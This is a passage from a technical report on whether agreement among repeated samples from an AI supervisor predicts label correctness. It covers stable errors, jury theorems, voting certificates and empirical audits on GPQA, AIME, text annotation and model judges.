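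If we take one sample per question as the label, we expect $540 + 15 + 100 = 655$ correct labels, an accuracy of 65.5%. Now suppose we draw ten samples per question, use the most common answer as the label, and keep only labels with at least eight votes. An answer with probability 0.9 gets eight, nine or ten votes with probability

$$0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930$$

An answer with probability 0.4 does so only 1.2% of the time, and one with probability 0.2 almost never. The expected numbers of labels that pass the filter are:

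| Questions | Number | Kept and correct | Kept and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 557.9 | under 0.1 |
| Misleading | 150 | under 0.1 | 139.5 |
| Hard | 250 | 3.1 | under 0.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 561.0 | 139.5 |

The filter keeps about 700 labels, of which 80.1% are correct. It removes almost every scattered error, and more than 99.9% of the remaining errors are stable ones from the misleading questions. Requiring all ten votes to agree leaves only about 262 labels, of which 80.0% are correct, so the stricter rule discards well over half of the kept labels without improving accuracy.

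Unlimited samples do not help either. The vote share approaches 0.9 on the easy and misleading questions and 0.4 on the hard ones. A cut-off of 0.8 then keeps all 750 easy and misleading questions. Of these, 600 have the right label, so accuracy stays at 80%.

Voting alone accounts for part of the improvement from 65.5% to 80%. If we keep all 1,000 questions and use the most common of the ten answers, 75.4% of the labels are correct. With unlimited samples that figure rises to 85%, because the right answer is then the most common on all 250 hard questions. At that point filtering lowers the share of correct labels, since it discards the hard questions, whose labels are now all correct, and keeps the misleading ones.

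The ranking also gets worse with unlimited samples. Every wrong label has a vote share of 0.9, while the correct labels have either 0.9 or 0.4. A correct label never outranks a wrong one and ties with it 600 times in 850, so the AUROC is 0.35, worse than guessing. Real questions do not fall into three tidy groups, and such a low figure is probably not typical. But the example shows that more samples can help voting correct errors while making the agreement score worse at detecting them.

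The 80% follows from a short formula. Call an answer stable if the supervisor gives it nearly every time, and let $s$ be the share of stable answers that are wrong. Let $h_r$ be the probability that a stable right answer passes the filter and $h_w$ the probability that a stable wrong answer does. Ignoring the few scattered answers that get through,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{high agreement}) = \frac{(1-s)\,h_r}{(1-s)\,h_r + s\,h_w}$$

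When right and wrong answers are equally stable, $h_r$ and $h_w$ cancel and the accuracy is $1 - s$. In the example, 150 of the 750 stable answers are wrong, so $s$ is 0.2 and the accuracy is 80%. If half of the stable answers were wrong, a unanimous label would have a 50% chance of being right.

A filter can beat $1 - s$ only if the supervisor repeats its mistakes less consistently than its correct answers. Suppose it gave the wrong answer to the misleading questions 70% of the time instead of 90%. Then $h_w$ would fall from 0.93 to 0.38, and 91% of the labels kept after ten samples would be correct. More samples would also help, because the wrong answer's vote share on every misleading question would settle near 0.7, below the cut-off, and the filter would remove all of those questions. This benefit depends on the same gap in consistency. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency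 Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) makes the related point that voting discards wrong answers when they are scattered but keeps them when they are concentrated.

### Why ten matching votes are not ten witnesses

Ten matching samples from one supervisor are weaker evidence than matching accounts from ten strangers who each saw an accident, because the samples are not independent. A supervisor that is right 65.5% of the time has odds of 1.9 to 1 of being right on any one vote. If the votes were independent evidence about a yes-or-no question, each matching vote would multiply the odds by another 1.9, and ten of them would give about 600 to 1. For the supervisor in the example, the odds after ten matching votes are 4 to 1.

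| Matching votes, none dissenting | Correct, if votes were independent evidence | Correct, in the 1,000-question example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 78.3% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 80.0% |

The first couple of matching answers are informative because they make it unlikely that the question is hard. After that, the question is almost certainly either easy or misleading, and another matching answer is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

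The samples are still independent once we fix the question, and with it the supervisor's probabilities, so one vote doesn't help us predict the next. But we are trying to learn the correct answer without knowing which type of question we have, and the votes aren't independent given the correct answer alone. If we know only that the correct answer is Canberra, a vote for Sydney makes further votes for Sydney more likely, because it suggests that the question is misleading.

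Juries have the same problem. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives the example of an innocent person whose hair blows to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and adding jurors does not add evidence. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence but not given the defendant's guilt or innocence. The paper proves that if each juror is more likely than not to reach the best possible reading of the evidence, then as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In the 1,000-question example, the supervisor's training and the prompt take the place of the evidence. They mislead it on 150 questions, so the accuracy of voting levels off at 85%. *Jury theorems*, a survey of this field, concludes that the idea of infallible large groups is wrong in almost all real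 applications.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation $\rho$. Survey researchers, for example, use it to allow for the fact that members of one household tend to give similar answers. If $\theta$ is the supervisor's chance of being right on a question and $\bar\theta$ its average over all the questions,

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

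Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent samples that would estimate the supervisor's overall accuracy as precisely as $N$ samples of one question. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.44, so ten samples are equivalent to about two independent ones, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 2.3 however many samples are drawn. This value of $\rho$ is realistic, since Bay and Yearick estimated correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. At those correlations, ten thousand samples per problem were equivalent to about two independent ones for estimating a model's accuracy. It is therefore better to estimate a supervisor's general reliability by asking it more questions than by sampling the same ones more often.

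This correction applies to estimating average accuracy. It does not limit how well repeated sampling can find the most common answer to a particular question, because the samples for a single question are independent.

### Why the votes cannot reveal stable errors

The formula for accuracy depends on $s$, the share of stable answers that are wrong, and no calculation on the votes can determine it. If the answer key for the 1,000 questions changed so that the leading answer was right on the 150 misleading questions as well, $s$ would fall from 20% to zero, but every vote would stay the same. Another answer key would raise $s$ to 100%. Vote share, margin, entropy and any other statistic calculated from the votes would have the same value under every key.

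Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version. They consider AI agents that decide whether to pass items, such as documents in a lawsuit, to a human assessor. Suppose the agents' decisions depend on the truth only through some information $Z$ about the item. Given $Z$, let $g$ be the probability that the agents collectively accept the item and $\eta$ the probability that it really deserves acceptance. The chance that they decide correctly is

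$$g\,\eta + (1-g)(1-\eta)$$

Watching the agents can reveal $g$ but not $\eta$, because $\eta$ has no effect on how they vote. If they always accept such an item, $g$ is 1 and the accuracy equals $\eta$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The proof holds for any number of agents and any voting rule. It also applies to repeated sampling, where $Z$ is the prompt and the votes are random draws that depend only on it.

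*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of how the problem can persist even when most answers are good. A model chooses equally often among ten actions, nine sound and one bad, so each proposal has a 90% chance of being sound. But each action is proposed equally often whichever one is bad, so even unlimited sampling would not show which to avoid.

Contradictions can reveal some errors without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both claims, they must agree on something false. Counting these cases gives a lower limit on the rate of shared error. In the paper's example, this method caught six shared errors but missed four in which both models consistently chose the false claim, because these looked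 the same as agreement on the truth. Stable errors are usually consistent in this way, so contradictions would catch only some of them.

Researchers have found ways to estimate reliability without labels, but each requires an assumption that they cannot confirm from the votes. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) assumes that several different classifiers make independent errors. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) assumes that labellers are mostly right, because labellers who were mostly wrong would produce statistically identical data. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that agreement patterns can identify the reliabilities of several language models, provided each model is equally reliable on every question. Misleading questions violate that condition. Repeated sampling also gives the method little usable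 information, because the method treats all the samples from one model as a single expert's answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban consider another possible assumption, that no single wrong answer takes more than $1/L$ of the total probability of error. No wrong answer can then have a probability above $1/L$, so a leading answer above that level must be correct. On the hard questions in the example, $L$ is 3, and a vote share of 0.4 is enough. $L$ is 1 on the misleading questions, where even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct. A label with 40% agreement on a hard question can therefore be safer than one with 90% agreement on a misleading question.

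Measuring $L$ requires correct answers, so Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on questions with known answers and then applying the threshold elsewhere. They tested three models that answer questions about charts. On questions where the most frequent answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which would put the threshold at roughly 0.67 to 0.75. But half of those errors were more concentrated than the median, so agreement above a threshold based on the median would not guarantee a correct answer.

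A few correct labels are much more useful than many extra votes. In the example, checking a random 100 of the 700 kept labels would estimate their accuracy to within about eight percentage points, but someone has to be able to check them.

Even with labels, having only a few samples per question limits what can be learned about larger votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies answers that are simply right or wrong. Ten samples on each of many labelled questions are enough to work out the accuracy of a majority vote over any odd number of samples up to nine, but not, in general, over 101. Adding more questions doesn't solve this, because two populations of questions can give the same results at ten samples per question and still differ in the accuracy of larger votes.

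### What guarantees for majority voting certify

Several papers offer mathematical guarantees for majority voting, and their titles can sound as though they solve this problem. Like the bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, they guarantee only that the vote has found the supervisor's leading answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) includes an early proof for language models. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give sharper results. If there are $m$ possible answers, the leading one has probability $p_1$ and the runner-up has $p_2$, then the chance that a vote over $N$ samples misses the leading answer is at most

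$$(m-1)\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)^N$$

More samples lower the upper bound on the chance that the most frequent answer in the sample differs from the supervisor's most probable answer. On a misleading question, where the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the correct one with probability 0.1, six samples bring this bound below 5%. On a hard question, where the correct answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have probability 0.2 each, it takes 118 samples, about twenty times as many. The bound is valid in both cases because it applies to the supervisor's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

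The formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows in advance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan therefore add a rule for when to stop sampling, based on an imaginary bet. In the version by Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, we choose a candidate answer before sampling and start with one unit of money. Each vote for the candidate multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda$, each vote for its rival multiplies it by $1 - \lambda$, and other votes leave it unchanged. If the candidate is not truly more likely than the rival, the bet makes no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%, even if we check the total after every vote. With $\lambda = 0.5$, eight straight votes for the candidate bring the total to 25.6, which is enough to conclude that the candidate leads.

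The full method needs more votes than this because it also has to rule out rival answers that have not appeared yet. Halving the candidate's lead roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Ota and colleagues say the method provides "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness".

Such a certificate covers only one question. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows what can go wrong when someone treats it as evidence about the supervisor in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested whether an answer chosen from a pilot sample had more than half of the probability. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems, the chosen answer's average probability was not above half. Yet the single-question test, with a nominal error rate of 5%, gave a positive result on 24% of the problems. Those results could be valid for the individual problems, because the model did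 have a majority answer to some of them. To support a general claim, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe treat each question as one observation. For a fixed total number of samples, the most precise plan is to draw one sample from each of many questions.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, show the converse, that when a wrong answer is the most common one, the chance that voting returns the right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. On a misleading question from the example, their bound on that chance is 0.6% after ten votes. They found that, for each of two models, a wrong answer was the most common one on more than a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

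Li and Long also provide a guarantee about correctness, but it uses an answer key. With 659 labelled GSM8K problems, they could certify with 95% confidence that a five-sample vote by GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of at most 10.9%. The vote's error rate on held-out problems was 3.9%, so the bound is loose. It applies to the average over similar problems and does not identify which answers are wrong. It also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the labelled ones, which is hard to ensure if people can label only questions easier than those they need the supervisor to answer.

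## How well agreement has predicted correctness

Agreement usually ranks labels better than chance, but the accuracy of the top-ranked labels is much harder to predict. Published measurements seem to conflict. On graduate-level science questions, almost half of one OpenAI model's high-agreement answers were wrong. On competition mathematics, agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones more than 90% of the time for two open models. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions, the answer formats and the statistics.

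### Ding's audit of 265,000 samples

The data for Ding's audit came from a graduate computer science course, in which 53 participants sampled answers from the nano, mini and full versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant compared nano with mini, mini with the full model, or mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, using the same questions for both conditions. They sampled at temperature 1 and drew 50 answers per question on AIME and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

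Ding computed the rank correlation between a question's vote share and whether its most common answer was right. A correlation of zero would mean that higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy. All twelve combinations of condition and benchmark gave positive correlations, from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The GPQA results also show what happens if we trust only answers with at least 80% agreement:

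| Model on GPQA | Average vote share | All majority answers: wrong | Share with 80% agreement or more | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The full model repeated its answers most often, but the cut-off helped it least, lowering its error rate only from 52% to 48%. The same cut-off lowered mini's error rate from 42% to 28% when mini wrote out its reasoning. A smaller check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but does not test this explanation.

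Ding compared vote share with two ways of asking the model how sure it is, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Vote share had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the average of ten self-ratings from 0 to 100 and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked about its own answer. With so few questions, this order could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for vote share alone ran from 0.05 to 0.57. The self-ratings were readable for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and only three of 50 on AIME. Averaging the ranks of the signals did not improve the correlation (0.30), but it lowered the expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13.

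Participants in the course wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between mini and the full model with known versions, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples each. The full model was again more consistent (an average vote share of 0.89 against 0.82), but each model answered 48% of the questions correctly. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for the full model and 0.41 for mini, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the full model is more consistent without being more accurate, but the claim that agreement predicts its correctness less well depends mostly on the course data. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so some unanimous "errors" may be correct.

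### Two small models on GPQA

Weak supervisors are often smaller than GPT-4.1. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. Compared with taking one sample, majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

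Both results can be true because the losses are mostly small and the gains can be large. If a model gives the right answer 15% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 15 percentage points. If the right answer is the most common one, at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points, enough to offset four 15-point losses. The largest gains in the experiment were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

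Bahuguna also grouped the questions by vote share and counted how often the most common answer was right:

| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Qwen's high-agreement answers were clearly more accurate than its other answers, but nearly half of them were still wrong. Llama's high-agreement answers were no more accurate than its other answers. A single sample from Llama was right only 27.3% of the time, when guessing would be right 25% of the time, so its answers reflected little knowledge that agreement could measure. Llama also had few high-agreement answers, so their true accuracy could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

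Bahuguna tested whether a program could use agreement to decide which questions to vote on. The program draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise it votes over 64 samples. This method scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as voting on every question (36.9% and 31.3%). None of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have given 48.6% and 44.0%, but those figures are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score the answers.

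Bahuguna regards the gate's failure as unexplained. It may fail partly because it rarely changes the answer. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 samples will usually pick the same answer, right or wrong, so stopping early reduces the number of samples but cannot correct an error that the supervisor makes consistently.

### Higher scores across eight models and five benchmarks

Althoubi reports much better results from 74,944 samples. Eight models each answered 1,171 benchmark questions eight times at temperature 0.6. The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning switched on and off, two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain open-ended competition mathematics questions. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten.

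| Benchmark | Models | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3, four settings | 0.918 to 0.956 |
| The other four, pooled | Qwen3, four settings | 0.805 to 0.893 |
| All five, pooled | all eight | 0.845 to 0.898 |
| MMLU-Pro | all eight | 0.723 to 0.868 |
| GPQA Diamond | all eight | 0.605 to 0.800 |

Agreement has predicted correctness well on mathematics and much less well on multiple choice. A score pooled across benchmarks can be higher than the scores on the separate benchmarks, because it also reflects how well agreement distinguishes an easy benchmark from a hard one. That distinction doesn't help someone filtering labels for a single task.

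Althoubi explains part of the drop on multiple choice with a "guessing ceiling". Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, where each guess has a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy $a$ is then $K + (1-K)c$, which gives

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The best possible confidence score would rank every known answer above every wrong one. But a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one from the model's side, so the score can do no better than a coin toss between those two. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

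$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B had the lowest score in the study, an AUROC of 0.605 on GPQA. Among its replies that named a valid option, 38.6% were right. If the model really was guessing among the four options when it lacked the answer, the share of answers that came from knowledge, $K$, is $(0.386-0.25)/0.75$, or about 0.181. About 47% of its correct answers then came from knowledge and 53% from luck, which limits any confidence score to an AUROC of $0.47 + 0.53/2$, or 0.735. The score of 0.605 is therefore closer to the best possible result than it appears.

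The ceiling accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 0.605 and a perfect score, and stable errors are an obvious candidate for the rest. Guessing explains less of the gap on MMLU-Pro, where the models were more accurate and a blind guess is right only 10% of the time. The ceilings there ranged from 0.98 to 0.99, but the observed scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.87.

All 16 multiple-choice results were below their ceilings, but the formula for the ceilings depends on how the model gets questions wrong. Althoubi points out that a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options, so it makes more lucky guesses than the formula assumes and its true ceiling is lower. A model with firm misconceptions makes fewer lucky guesses, so its true ceiling would be higher and the formula would attribute too much of the shortfall to luck.

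### Why the results look so different

Part of the difference between Ding and Althoubi is in the statistics. A rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot reach 1, because all the right answers tie with one another. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are right, and we ignore ties in the vote share, the correlation $\rho$ corresponds to

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

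If half the answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of only 0.87. Under the same assumption, Ding's correlations on GPQA convert to AUROCs of about 0.62 to 0.72, within Althoubi's range of 0.605 to 0.800 for the same benchmark. The two studies' GPQA results are therefore roughly consistent, although one study describes the relationship as weak and the other reports high scores overall.

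The answer format also matters. Wrong answers can vary more on AIME than on GPQA, which has only three wrong options per question. Ding's AIME correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.87, higher than the GPQA figures for every model. The majority answer was right less often on AIME than on GPQA in all six conditions, so the difference cannot be because AIME was easier.

Difficulty has more effect on the share of high-agreement answers that are right. The models in Althoubi's study got 84% to 96% of MATH-500 questions right with a single sample, so even a poor filter would have kept mostly correct answers. GPQA's question writers designed its wrong options to be plausible, which can lead a model to choose the same wrong one repeatedly. A weak supervisor's labels matter most on questions that are hard for it, so GPQA is probably the better guide to multiple-choice labels.

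How well agreement predicts correctness also depends on the model, but not consistently on its size. Ding found the lowest GPQA correlation in the largest model, whereas in Althoubi's study the larger model had the higher GPQA score in all four same-family pairs. Olmo-3-Think-32B had the highest score in that study, at 0.800. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3's wrong answers more alike, which also affects what agreement can detect.

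### Weighting votes by confidence

If a model is more confident when it is right, weighting each vote by its confidence should produce better labels. Althoubi tested seven such weightings. Six each used a single signal, such as token probabilities or reply length, and the seventh combined all six. Each was compared with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons.

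None of the tests showed a significant improvement from weighting the vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few differences, the tests could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely on these benchmarks.

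Bahuguna found a possible reason in the answer-token margin, measured across 12,672 new samples from Qwen2.5-7B. The margin is how much more likely the option letter the model wrote was than the next most likely one. Over the whole benchmark, it exceeded 10 (odds of about 22,000 to 1) for 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. Between right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The margin therefore helped a little in identifying which questions the model had got right, but not in choosing between its conflicting answers to the same question.

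The model also gave high probability to its answers in samples that disagreed with the majority. On 69 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for the test, those samples had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to 1. The model's reasoning had apparently settled the answer before it wrote the option letter. These measurements come from one model, and Bahuguna did not use them to build a weighted vote.

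Extra signals are more likely to help with filtering because it compares labels for different questions. But agreement already seems to capture most of what those signals offer. Althoubi combined six signals, including agreement, and the combination's mean AUROC was only 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks Althoubi had not used to fit the combination, the mean difference rounded to 0.000.

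### Repeated labels in text annotation

Much labelling work involves sorting texts into categories rather than answering exam questions, as when social scientists classify speeches, news reports and survey answers. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) used GPT-4 to repeat 27 such tasks from published studies, and treated the original human labels as correct. They used only data that was not publicly available, so that GPT-4 would not have seen the answers in training. GPT-4 labelled each text at least seven times at temperature 0.6, always choosing between two categories.

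All the labels agreed for 85.1% of the texts, and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher on those texts than on the rest. This is a useful difference, but average accuracy across the tasks was 85.5%, and combining the three figures gives a less comfortable picture. For 1,000 texts, we would expect roughly:

| Labels | Texts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 851 | 99 |
| Some disagreement | 149 | 46 |

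Keeping only unanimous labels would lower the error rate from 14.5% to about 11.6%, and about two thirds of the errors would remain. These numbers are approximate because they treat an average over tasks as an average over texts. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Still, they show how agreement can predict correctness but miss most of the errors, because nearly all the labels are unanimous.

Some of those errors may be in the human labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders per text. The models generally agreed more with the coders' majority label than with individual coders, by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a unanimous model label conflicts with one person's judgment, the person may be wrong.

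Most studies of repeated annotation report only how stable the labels are. *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (2023) repeated each prompt ten times and found that pooling the repetitions made the labels more consistent. We would expect this whether or not the pooled labels are correct. Stability also depends heavily on the task. In *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025), GPT-4 annotated the same protest reports 25 times. The intraclass correlation between runs was 0.934 for whether police were present but only 0.518 for the size of the protest.

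Even without accuracy figures for each level of agreement, we can sometimes calculate the minimum share of items that got the same wrong answer on every run. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a language model to predict fans' ratings of their experience from what they wrote. The prediction was the same on all three runs for 80.9% of 11,020 sessions, and it matched the fan's own rating 67% of the time. If the 67% applies to the same sessions, 33% of the predictions were wrong but only 19.1% of the sessions varied, so at least about 14% of the sessions had the same wrong prediction every time. The share is probably higher, since some of the varying predictions must have been right.

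Labels were even more stable in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), where two rounds of labelling by one Llama model had an alpha of 0.99. The model agreed notably less with crowd workers than with itself. Because the crowd's labels are noisy, we can't infer from this gap how often the model was wrong. But the two rounds were so similar that comparing them could hardly have identified the wrong labels, however many there were.

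### Repeated verdicts from model judges

Developers also use language models as judges to score replies or choose the better of two, and these verdicts can serve as weak labels for training a student. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same replies and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs.

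Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the human average was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama was a worse judge than Qwen despite being more consistent, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. Filtering out the replies that Llama scored inconsistently would have removed only about eight of the 300.

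Other judges vary much more. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, but the rate varied widely between pairs. One judge never varied on eight pairs and the other never varied on ten, while verdicts on a few pairs were split almost evenly. A majority over 11 trials matched the majority over all 50 about 95% of the time. The experiment had no human labels, so this result shows how many trials are needed to find a judge's usual verdict, but not whether that verdict is correct.

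Repeated verdicts from one judge can also share nearly all their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the error correlation within juries made up of copies of one model, using LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two replies follows the instructions. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula for effective sample size, even unlimited verdicts from one of these Qwen3 judges are worth at most 1.06 independent ones for estimating its accuracy. For the MiniMax judges, the limit is about 1.5.

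Using different models as judges should reduce shared errors, but their disagreement still predicts errors only modestly. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) measured how well the entropy of a panel's votes predicted errors in its majority verdict in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*. Across five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Keeping only the half of the verdicts with the least disagreement lowered the error rate from 23% to 10% on MMLU, but only from 37% to 31% on LLMBar. Repeated votes from a single judge would probably predict errors no better, because they share more errors.

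### Ranking labels and trusting a threshold

A high AUROC is enough to justify preferring labels with more agreement, but it does not tell us how accurate those labels are. Suppose a cut-off keeps 80% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. The accuracy of what it keeps depends on how accurate the supervisor was to begin with:

| Supervisor's accuracy | Accuracy of the kept labels |
|---|---|
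| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 30% | 53% |

The filter separates correct labels from incorrect ones equally well in all three cases, so a vote share that is safe to rely on for an easy task can be nearly useless for a hard one.

Althoubi found that rankings also transfer between models better than confidence levels do. A combination of signals fitted on Gemma-3 models and applied to Olmo-3 models had an AUROC of 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a combination fitted on Olmo-3. However, its expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the combination fitted on Olmo-3. Someone using the transferred scores would have ranked the labels nearly as well but badly misjudged how many were correct.

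Acting on agreement can lower accuracy even when agreement ranks questions usefully. Ding simulated a system that kept a cheap model's answer when agreement was high and otherwise passed the question to a more expensive model. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% for passing on the same number of questions at random, but using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. Agreement had picked out harder questions, but the more expensive model was no better at answering them.

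A cut-off that looks good on one set of questions may also fail on another. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, studied a judge developed by Squoosh, a company that sells automated reviews of web pages. The judge compared screenshots of two versions of a page and predicted which had won a real test with visitors. It voted at least 16 times per test, with the images in both orders. Dooskin scored it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions. Kappa was 0.14 across 330 tests, 0.29 on the roughly half where at least 80% of the votes agreed, and 0.27 on those where the votes were unanimous.

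Dooskin then fixed the unanimity rule in advance and applied it to 109 new tests. The judge was unanimous on 33 of them, about the expected share, but kappa on those 33 was −0.10. The judge was right on 75.8% of them, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9%. An earlier run had been unanimous on 31 of the same tests, with the same verdict each time. Dooskin calls this kind of unanimity "one deterministic prior expressed many times". Thirty-three verdicts are too few to show that the rule never works, but they give no support for relying on it.

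An agreement cut-off needs checking against known answers from the task where it will be used. For text annotation, Pangakis and colleagues recommend that at least two experts label the same random sample of 250 to 1,250 texts, or more texts if a category is very rare.

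## Errors the supervisor repeats

Agreement cannot reveal an error that the supervisor makes every time, no matter how many samples are drawn. Such errors are common on hard questions. In Ding's audit, two or three people usually sampled GPT-4.1's answers to each GPQA question, each using their own prompt. Ding calls a result confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agree but no more than 30% are correct. At least one person got a confidently wrong result on half of the questions, and everyone who tried the question did on 28%.

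### Stable errors and model size

Tan and colleagues define stable errors in a way that a program can apply. The model answers a question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They classify a wrong greedy answer as a stable error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, judged by two-way entailment, and as an inconsistent error if even one sample differs.

Requiring all 15 samples to match is a strict test. A supervisor that gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time will produce 15 matching samples only about a fifth of the time ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$). Most such errors therefore count as inconsistent, although nearly all would pass a filter requiring eight votes out of ten. The low temperature makes the samples more alike, so more errors count as consistent than would at a higher temperature.

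Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The following invented figures for two supervisors and 1,000 questions show what such a trend could mean for a filter:

| | Smaller supervisor | Larger supervisor |
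|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 400 | 700 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Divided and right | 200 | 100 |
| Divided and wrong | 300 | 100 |

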